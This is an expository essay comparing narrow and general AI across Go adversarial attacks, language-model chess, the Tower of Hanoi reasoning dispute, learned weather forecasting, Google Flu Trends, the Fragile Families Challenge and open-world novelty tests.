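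Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start some practice games from positions that showed the attack. The second was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was to use a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the network's structure. All three failed against newly trained adversaries, and the new type of network also lost to the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 passes per move. The following table gives results from both studies.

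| KataGo's defence | Adversary's strategy | KataGo's search passes per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| **Practice on attack positions, 2023 version** | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **Practice on attack positions, 2024 version** | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
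| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences had some effect. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, and more search made it harder to exploit. But slight variations on the ring defeated it again, although people find them no harder to answer than the original. The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat.

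Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself gains little by building or attacking such rings, so it may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails on rings. They have not proved this, but it would be a case of distribution shift in which every move was legal and no rule had changed. A program can practise every position in noughts and crosses, but even billions of Go positions are a negligible fraction of 10¹⁷², so an opponent can choose a part of the game that the program has barely practised.

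### Language models at chess

The opposite case is a general system in a simple game. Language models have improved quickly at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one model tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average user of the website chess.com, who is rated 611. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These ratings use the scale of another website, Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Both models are therefore strong players by ordinary standards, but well below the best people and further below the engines.

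These estimates are rough. Each model played only 32 games, partly because a single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, rated GPT-5.6 Sol at only 1587 in November 2026. Its top-rated language model was Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, but that rating was based on 13 games and had a margin of about 200 points either way. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. On a third test, Kaggle Game Arena, where models receive the game as text and have no help from other programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro led in April 2026 with only 1415, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The ratings evidently depend on the test as well as the model, but no general language model was rated near the best engines on any of these tests.

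Strength at chess doesn't closely follow general ability either. The leaderboard rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, at 1643 and GPT-5.4, a far more capable model from 2026, at 1148. The older model may have trained on more records of chess games, but we can't tell this from the ratings alone.

A lack of training on chess limits the general models more than their type of network does. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model with the architecture of Llama, a family of language models, that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess.

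As another remedy, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The combined system, called Queen, chooses moves and explains them. It reached a rating of 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster, with about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading general models. At an early stage of training, the version with the Leela network was rated 1782, while a version that used a written list of the pieces and their squares in its place lost all 32 of its games. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the Leela network alone is rated 2987. Queen is thus 290 points weaker than the narrow network inside it, but Leela cannot explain its moves.

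The general models gave better explanations than Queen, the best player of the three. On a scale from 1 to 5 for the accurate use of chess concepts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and Queen 2.76. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so its own score deserves some caution, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above Queen too.

In one test, most of the general models were no better than a narrow chess engine at recognising an impossible position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position with a white pawn on the first rank, which cannot occur because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position, but four other language models and the chess engine Stockfish returned numerical evaluations. The test covers a single position, and the models are from 2025.

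### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Chess has an opponent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The player can use a third peg but may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

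The other puzzles were a blocks world, a game in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and compared some of them with versions that answer directly. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The direct versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

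Length alone does not easily explain two of the findings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

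*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), published the same month, objects that the experiment partly measured something else. It argues that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the solution for fifteen disks needs more than 300,000 if each move takes ten tokens. It also objects that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so no model could have passed those tests.

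Both objections hold for the largest puzzles but don't explain the earliest failures. At ten tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and River Crossing with three pairs has a solution. A better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without an error in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Accuracy would then collapse even if the model got no worse at individual moves. Accumulated errors don't explain the River Crossing failures, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

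The *Comment* also reports a test in which the models wrote a short program to print the solution for fifteen disks instead of listing the moves. They did so with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the program is a common textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Still, the result fits the finding that supplying the method made no difference. The models probably had the method already, but they failed to carry it out for hundreds of steps without error.

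The Apple study tested models from early 2025, so its collapse points don't show the limits of current models. The chess leaderboard gives a rough idea of how later models have improved at keeping track of a position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, which was in the study, made a legal move on its first attempt 86% of the time, compared with 98% for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek-R1, also in the study, managed 80%, compared with 99.8% for a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. An error rate of 0.2% per move would still spoil most attempts at a ten-disk tower, which takes at least 1,023 moves, because the chance of making them all without an error is about 13% (0.998¹⁰²³).

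### Working unaided or with a program

A model that can run the program it has written may produce all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks without an error. Someone who only wants the puzzle solved can let the model do this, so its score without running the program matters very little to them, but that score is relevant to the claim that a general system already has the abilities of narrow ones.

Writing a program on the spot helps much less in chess. A short program that examines every possible game would never finish, and a fast one needs a good way to judge positions, which AlphaZero learned from billions of training examples. A general model with enough time and hardware might train such a program itself, and one with internet access could download Stockfish. The model's moves would then be superhuman, but the skill would come from a narrow program. This is a good way to build a useful system,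 and it shows that general AI can use narrow AI without replacing it.

In chess, a general model is much weaker than a specialised one unless it uses a specialised program, even though the game is about as controlled as a system can be. This contradicts the rule of thumb that general AI can do everything narrow AI does and more. Simple rules don't make a system easy either, because their length doesn't indicate whether there is a short method for quickly finding the right moves. Chess and the Tower of Hanoi both have a few known rules, but such a method exists for the Tower of Hanoi, and nobody has found one for perfect chess.

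## Specialised programs that predict weather, epidemics and human lives

The rule of thumb also implies that narrow AI should fail on complex systems. Learned weather models, the earlier example of narrow AI on a complex system, are a good test. Some equally narrow programs that predict epidemics and people's lives have done much worse, so comparing them with the weather models may show which properties make a system hard to predict.

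### How errors grow

Winds carry heat and moisture, which change the air pressure, which in turn changes the winds. A small error in the measurements therefore spreads and grows. If an initial error e₀ doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

A forecast stays useful until this error reaches the largest one that its user can accept, E. Solving for t gives

t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

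Suppose errors double every two days, the initial temperature is wrong by 0.1°C, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2°C. The error can grow 32-fold, or five doublings, before that point, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the initial error to 0.05°C allows one more doubling, which adds two days.

The formula only works while the error is small. Eventually the forecast differs from the real weather about as much as two random days in the same season differ, and the error stops growing. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms also double faster than errors in large ones, so better measurements extend the forecast by less than the formula predicts.

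Hakim and Agrawal (2026) give an example of this sensitivity in *Gray Swan Factory*. They simulated Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, with small changes to its initial conditions. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. They searched for changes that would produce this result, so a random error of the same size would usually have a much smaller effect.

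Forecasters deal with this sensitivity by running a model many times from slightly different initial conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble. If a hurricane reaches Jamaica in nearly all the runs, forecasters can be fairly confident about its path, but not if the predicted paths scatter across the Caribbean.

An ensemble measures the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross says weather patterns can be predicted at most a week or two ahead (*Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*). Forecasts of average conditions can go further, but ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) describes forecasting the third and fourth weeks ahead as still very challenging.

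Forecasts for a whole season can also be badly wrong. In April 2026, forecasters at Colorado State University expected the Atlantic hurricane season to have 73% of its average storm energy, a measure that combines the storms' strength and duration. They lowered this to 41% by August, but the season ended with 16%, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). An exceptionally strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, changed the winds over the Atlantic and prevented storms from forming.

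### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces most of this calculation with a neural network. The network takes the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid, at several heights, and predicts their values a few hours later. A grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree has about a million points at each height. The program feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

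The training examples mostly come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between weather stations. Four states a day from 1979 to 2015 give about 54,000 examples. That is far fewer than the nearly three billion positions AlphaZero trained on, but each example covers the whole globe. Training reduces the difference between the state the network predicts and the state that came next in the record. Many models then train further on more recent data. ECMWF trained the latest version of its learned ensemble for 300,000 steps on data from 1979 to 2022, then for 7,900 steps on its own operational estimates of the weather from 2018 to 2024.

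Once trained, learned weather models are much faster than physics-based ones. Freedman (2025) explains in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that they need minutes, sometimes on a desktop computer, rather than hours on a supercomputer. But *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most learned models still depend on ECMWF's physics-based system for both their training data and their initial conditions.

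The choice of error measure affects what a learned model predicts. Many early models minimised the squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town has an even chance of 20°C or 30°C tomorrow, depending on when a cold front arrives. A forecast of 25°C has a squared error of 25 either way, while a forecast of 20°C has an average squared error of 50. The best forecast by this measure is therefore 25°C, which is not one of the possible outcomes. Newer probabilistic models instead produce an ensemble of forecasts, about half of which should be near 20°C and half near 30°C.

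### Operational forecasts in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF began running its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and added a learned ensemble that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned versions' errors were typically 5–15% lower for most variables. Their rainfall forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning.

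This is a large improvement by the standards of the field. Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that the physics-based model's errors in five-day forecasts of pressure patterns and of temperatures about 1.5 km up have fallen by 40% since 1985, and that AIFS reduced them by a further 10%. But AIFS's temperature forecasts were worse than the physics-based ones in mountainous areas.

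Hurricanes provide a harder test, because forecasters need both the path and the strength of a single storm. The US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its operations for the first time in 2025. It measures a forecast's skill against a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for a storm's path is a statistical formula that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. The centre's official Atlantic forecasts, which people prepare with the help of many models, had a skill of 72% two days ahead, meaning that their error was 28% of the baseline's. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that an ensemble from Google DeepMind was the only model to beat the official forecasts at 12 to 72 hours, and its advantage was slight.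 In a preliminary comparison reported by TechSpot, the DeepMind model's average error five days ahead was 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main US physics-based model.

Learned models have had more difficulty predicting a storm's strength than its path. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, but its strength depends on processes near its centre that a coarse grid represents poorly. AIFS predicted the paths of the 2025 storms very well but had practically no skill with their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The DeepMind model did well at both. Kate Musgrave, a researcher who evaluates such models, attributes this to extra training data on how past hurricanes developed (KIOS, *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends*, 2025). More specialised training data was therefore at least part of the solution.

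In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the DeepMind model was still about as accurate as the official forecasts of storm strength. But the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects for their past errors, as Local 10 reports in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

In 2026 ECMWF also encountered distribution shift when it changed how its physics-based system produces the estimates of current weather that AIFS uses as its initial conditions. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, in tests with the new estimates, the existing version's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, even though the atmosphere itself had not changed. Further training on less than six months of the new estimates removed the problem almost everywhere, but a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

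### Record heat and unusually strong storms

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, but warnings matter most when the weather is extreme. A network trained on past weather might be unreliable outside the range of that data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on temperatures and winds that broke the 1979 to 2017 records for their location and calendar month. The year 2020 alone had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although one heatwave could break records at many neighbouring points.

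The learned models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperatures better overall than ECMWF's physics-based model, but a third, Pangu-Weather, did not. For record-breaking temperatures, the physics-based model beat all three at almost all forecast lengths. The more a new heat record exceeded the old one, the more the learned models underestimated it, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

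Two studies from October 2026 cast doubt on how far this conclusion extends. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the winner depended on the scoring method. Suppose a forecaster predicts record heat every day. If researchers only check the days when a record fell, this forecaster looks excellent, because the false alarms don't count. The physics-based model tended to win on tests of this kind. It predicted records more often and had more false alarms, while the learned models missed more records. The learned models generally won when the scoring counted both kinds of error, but one such score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so it isn't neutral either. (Zhang's group had also checked the cases in which a model predicted a record, and the physics-based model won there too.)

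Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair. The learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested minimise squared error, so they predict an average, which will rarely be extreme, whereas the physics-based forecast was a single possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind and a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

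| Ensemble | Improvement for all temperatures, three days ahead | Improvement for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physics-based, uncorrected** | Baseline | Baseline | 39–45% |
| **Physics-based, corrected** | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| **GenCast** | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| **WeatherNext 2** | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The improvement for records is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record is broken and 0.09 if none is. Unlike a check of record days alone, this score also penalises false alarms.

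The last column gives ranges because the result varied with forecast length. After the correction, the physics-based ensemble matched the learned ones on missed records but still did worse on the other two measures. These results cover only heat in a single year, so they don't settle the question for cold or wind. They do show that not all learned models shared the failure on record heat.

The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. GenCast did so for 78%. But both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble's estimates of those winds were closer.

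Unlike these tests, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the training data. The researchers trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on different versions of the weather record. One version left out every state that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. Another left out the same number of states, chosen at random from the rest, and so kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

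In the training data without strong storms, the pressure in the tropics never fell below 988 hectopascals. The networks trained on it barely predicted pressures below 980, although the pressure in the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The networks trained on the randomly shortened record did about as well as those trained on the full one, so having less data did not cause the errors. All the networks were similarly accurate on ordinary weather, so forecasters would have had no warning of the problem.

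The networks could apply what they had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but they could not predict storms stronger than any they had seen. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the networks still predicted some Category 5 storms there, though not as well as with the full record. Strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for missing tropical ones, probably because a different physical process drives them. FourCastNet, the model tested here, is older than the probabilistic models, and nobody in these studies repeated the experiment on them.

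### Protein structure

Protein structure prediction is another success for narrow AI on a system with many interacting parts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and two amino acids far apart on the chain can end up side by side and hold each other in place. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, using about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures researchers had measured but not yet published, its median error in the position of the backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 is much less reliable for the parts of a protein that have no stable shape, and so no single structure to predict.

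### Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

Google launched a program in 2008 that estimated current flu levels in the United States from web searches. People with flu often look up their symptoms, so the searches might reveal an outbreak before doctors' reports did. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from a 2022 book by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Google's engineers analysed some 50 million search terms, tested 450 million candidate formulas, and chose one that used 45 terms.

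The program missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which began in March and peaked in October. It had learned from previous years that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. The engineers then increased the number of search terms to about 160. The revised program worked for a while, but between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu-related visits to doctors in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed it in 2015.

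Gigerenzer and three colleagues later compared the program with a rule that predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu will be the same this week as last week. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the average share was 1.8%. Google's estimates were wrong by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the rule's by 0.20. If this rule is the baseline in the National Hurricane Center's formula, Google Flu Trends had a skill of −90%.

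This comparison is somewhat harsh. Last week's figure is a strong baseline because flu levels rarely change much in a week, and Google was trying to estimate flu levels without waiting for the official figures that the rule requires. The rule is also always a week late when an outbreak begins. Still, Google had access to the official figures. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that combining somewhat older official figures with Google's estimates was substantially more accurate than using either alone. So the searches did contain useful information, and the program failed partly because Google didn't correct it with recent data.

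### The Fragile Families Challenge, 2017

In 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which they organised to find out how well anyone could predict the course of people's lives. The data came from a long-running study of American children born around 2000 and covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. Participants predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They received the true outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used other families for the final test. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

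The organisers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that squared errors are 20% smaller than when predicting the average, but the typical error is only about 11% smaller, since √0.8 is about 0.89. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple regression that used four variables, three about the mother and one taken at age nine that was related to the outcome.

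The size of the errors depended mainly on the family and little on the method, and different methods tended to go wrong on the same families. This suggests that the data lacked necessary information, such as whether a child had a helpful teacher or a sudden illness after the age of nine. About 2,100 training families may also have been too few for the programs to find subtle patterns among thousands of variables. The programs date from 2017, and later methods or larger records might do better.

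### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer explains the failure of Google Flu Trends with what he calls the stable-world principle, which is that complex algorithms do best in stable, clearly defined situations with plenty of data. In unstable conditions, a forecaster should use a simpler method and may do best to ignore most past data.

The statistical argument for this, which Gigerenzer outlines in *Psychological AI*, starts from the formula

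total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the systematic error of a method that is too rigid to fit the facts. Variance measures how much the method's predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Leaving noise aside, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a complex program has no bias and a variance of 9. The rule's error is 5 and the program's is 9, so the rule is more accurate. With ten times as much data, the variances fall to roughly 0.1 and 0.9, which reduces the errors to 4.1 and 0.9 and makes the program much more accurate than the rule.

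This calculation assumes that the additional data come from the same process as the future cases. If the process changes, the program has a new bias that more old data can't remove. For example, Google's 50 million search terms did not help with a flu that arrived in spring.

The weather fits the principle only if "stable" means that the way one state of the atmosphere leads to the next stays the same. The weather itself is very unstable in the everyday sense, and it is also unstable in the mathematical sense because small errors grow. Learned models have decades of data about how one state leads to the next, and they beat simple rules by a wide margin. Protein structure fits as well, since a protein obeys the same chemistry as the ones in the training data.

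The principle would be circular if we called a system stable because a complex program predicted it. We need to judge stability separately, for instance by checking whether a relationship measured in one decade still holds in the next. The physics of the atmosphere does, but the relationship between flu and web searches doesn't, because many people searched for flu out of curiosity about the news rather than because they were ill.

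Record heat is a harder case for the principle. The physical laws are stable, but a warming climate produces temperatures absent from the record. This arguably makes the situation unstable, in which case complex programs should do badly. The early learned models did, but Wessel and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones don't. The physics-based model that outperformed the early ones is also very complex, so those earlier tests don't show that simple rules work better.

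The Fragile Families Challenge fits the principle least well. The organisers took the training and test families from the same study and measured their outcomes at the same age, so the world did not change between training and testing. The machine learning programs still predicted only slightly better than the regression. The principle also requires large amounts of data, and the study had many variables but only a few thousand families. That may explain the result, but stability alone was still not enough. If the survey missed the important events, collecting the same data on more families would not have helped much either.

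### What separates the successes from the failures

Five properties help explain these results. A program has an advantage if the laws stay the same, the variables are fixed, the record is long, people can quickly check the predictions, and the system doesn't react to them.

| Property | Weather | Protein structure | Flu from web searches | Life outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laws stay the same** | Yes | Yes | No | Roughly, during the study |
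| **Variables are fixed** | Yes, except when the estimates change | Yes | Same words, but changing reasons for searching | Yes, but important ones may be missing |
| **Length of record** | Decades, covering the globe | About 170,000 structures | 2003 to 2007 for the first version | About 2,100 training families |
| **Time needed to check** | Hours to days | Often months | Weeks | Years |
| **Reacts to predictions** | No | No | Possibly | Possibly, but not in the challenge |

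Four cases can't show how much each property matters, especially as the weather has all five and the social cases lack several at once. Some experiments on weather models are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. When ECMWF changed its estimates of the current weather, errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%, although the physical laws and the record stayed the same. The physics was also unchanged when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the record, but forecasts of such storms failed. A long record is therefore not enough if it leaves out the kind of event being forecast.

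The evidence is weakest for the last property, although the reason for including it is clear. A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course, but it might slow an epidemic by persuading people to stay at home, and the forecast would then look wrong. The table includes no direct test of this. Google's users were apparently reacting to news about swine flu, not to Google's estimates, and nobody acted on the predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge.

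The number of interacting parts is not one of the five properties. The atmosphere and large proteins both have an enormous number of them, but narrow programs predict both well, within the limits described above. So interaction among many parts is not an obstacle in itself, contrary to the usual form of the rule of thumb. It matters when it makes small errors grow, but that growth limits general AI too, because no program has the missing measurements.

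These failures don't show that general AI would have done better. The rule that beat Google Flu Trends was far narrower than Google's program, and the regression that nearly matched the best teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used only four of almost thirteen thousand variables. A more general system might have noticed that swine flu was in the news and allowed for it, and general models now take part in forecasting tournaments on questions of that kind. But a more general system still could not have extracted information from the Fragile Families data that the survey had not recorded.

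## Tests of AI in situations where the rules change

Learned weather models rely on physical laws that never change, and Go programs can lose to odd strategies even though the rules stay the same. Neither case shows the effect of openness alone. An experimenter can test for that effect by keeping the system small and changing it without warning. Any new failures must then come from the change, because the system is no larger and has no more interacting parts than before.

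Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, also separate openness from complexity. They call an environment open if its causes and effects change over time. They describe the Go board as artificial, simple and closed, ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) as complex and closed, and the surroundings people live in as complex and open. A game whose rules change without warning is simple and open, the remaining combination.

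### Eight levels of novelty and three jobs

Doctor and colleagues wrote their paper on complexity for a DARPA programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme sorts novelty into eight levels according to what changes. The examples in this table involve a robot that delivers parcels in an office building.

| Level | What changes | Example |
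|---|---|---|
| **1. Objects** | Things without goals of their own | The building gets its first glass door |
| **2. Agents** | Other actors | Another firm's cleaning robot starts using the corridors |
| **3. Actions** | What other actors do | Office workers begin riding scooters indoors |
| **4. Relations** | How things stand to each other | The post room moves to the top floor |
| **5. Interactions** | How things affect each other | Two robots at the same door now jam its sensor |
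| **6. Rules** | Constraints on everyone | All corridors become one-way |
| **7. Goals** | What other actors want | The cleaning robot's owner sets it to collect parcels too |
| **8. Events** | Things that happen without anyone's action | A power cut locks half the doors |

A change at a higher level isn't necessarily harder to handle. One-way corridors may only lengthen a few of the robot's routes, while a glass door that its sensors can't detect may stop it.

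SAIL-ON also separates three jobs, which *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) lists as detecting novelty, characterising it and adapting to it. After the corridors become one-way, the robot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has changed, and plan new routes. SAIL-ON usually calls the last job "accommodating" novelty.

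Changes are hard to detect because they are rare and ordinary surprises are common. Suppose the building changes on one day in a thousand, and the robot's detector catches every change but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. In a thousand days, it will raise about ten false alarms and one true one. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss some changes. The underwater vehicle described earlier had an extreme form of this problem, because its software made new plans in response to ordinary sensor noise.

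*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar sequence for programs that classify images. The program should reject images that belong to no known category, group them into new categories, and learn these without forgetting the old ones. Many existing methods reject an image when the program's confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a program that knows only cats and dogs might give a fox a 55% chance of being a dog and reject it. But it might also be 95% sure that the fox is a dog and accept it. Wang notes that such methods have no formal guarantees.

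### Changing the payoffs in a simple game

Kejriwal and colleagues measured how an AI system performs when it does none of the three jobs. They took fixed strategies for two games, changed the rules, and compared the results from before and after the change.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator nothing. Thirty strategies from a public library played each other for 100 rounds per pairing, under the original payoffs and under 20 altered sets. The impact of a change is the average absolute difference it makes to a strategy's score against an opponent. If one strategy's share against another falls from 0.6 to 0.4, that pairing counts as 0.2.

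| Payoffs | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | Baseline |
| **Everything multiplied by 100** | 600 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | No change |
| **Equal payoffs when choices differ** | 60 | 60 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Every pairing tied |
| **Lone cooperator favoured** | 6 | 1 | 1,110 | 15,200 | Cooperative strategies do much better |

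The size of the payoffs mattered little. Kejriwal and colleagues single out seven changes as having a high impact, and these are exactly the seven in which a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector. This is because the scoring compares the two players, who earn the same whenever they make the same choice, so only rounds in which their choices differ can put one ahead. A change that reverses who gains in those rounds therefore reverses the ranking, while multiplying every payoff does not affect it.

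This scoring also misses some large effects. Kejriwal and colleagues say that under the third set of payoffs in the table, the choice of strategy makes no difference to the payoff. The choice doesn't affect who wins, but two players earn 20,000 each if they choose differently and 60 each if they choose the same. Since one player's gain in relative score is always the other's loss, the average over all strategies stays at one half. The study can therefore show which strategies rise or fall relative to the others, but not whether they all do worse than they could.

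By the study's strictest test, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies changed significantly. The scores of strategies that always cooperate or always defect varied most, from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, varied very little, even though it did not detect or respond to any change. Its score was probably stable because it is the lone cooperator in at most one more round than its opponent.

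In the poker experiment, each pair of ten simple strategies played 1,000 hands under each of five rule changes, such as shuffling the ranking of hands or using only cards of ten and above. Swapping the players' hands before the cards were shown had the largest impact, about 0.09. The strategy that played at random had the highest average score under the changed rules. A strategy that never uses the rules does no worse when they change, so here too, steady performance isn't evidence of understanding.

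Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that even highly optimised strategies can be fragile. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because its poker strategies were not strong. One of the two most elaborate won only 24% of the money against the random player before any rule had changed. The experiment does show that changing a rule can alter how fixed strategies rank in a game with only two possible moves, so a rule change can cause problems even in a small, simple system.

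### Measuring the fall and the recovery

A fixed strategy can't recover after the rules change, so a fuller test has to follow an AI system for some time afterward. Xu and Ren propose measuring how far performance falls, how quickly it rises again, and what level it finally reaches. Their paper reports no results, but an example shows why all three measures are needed.

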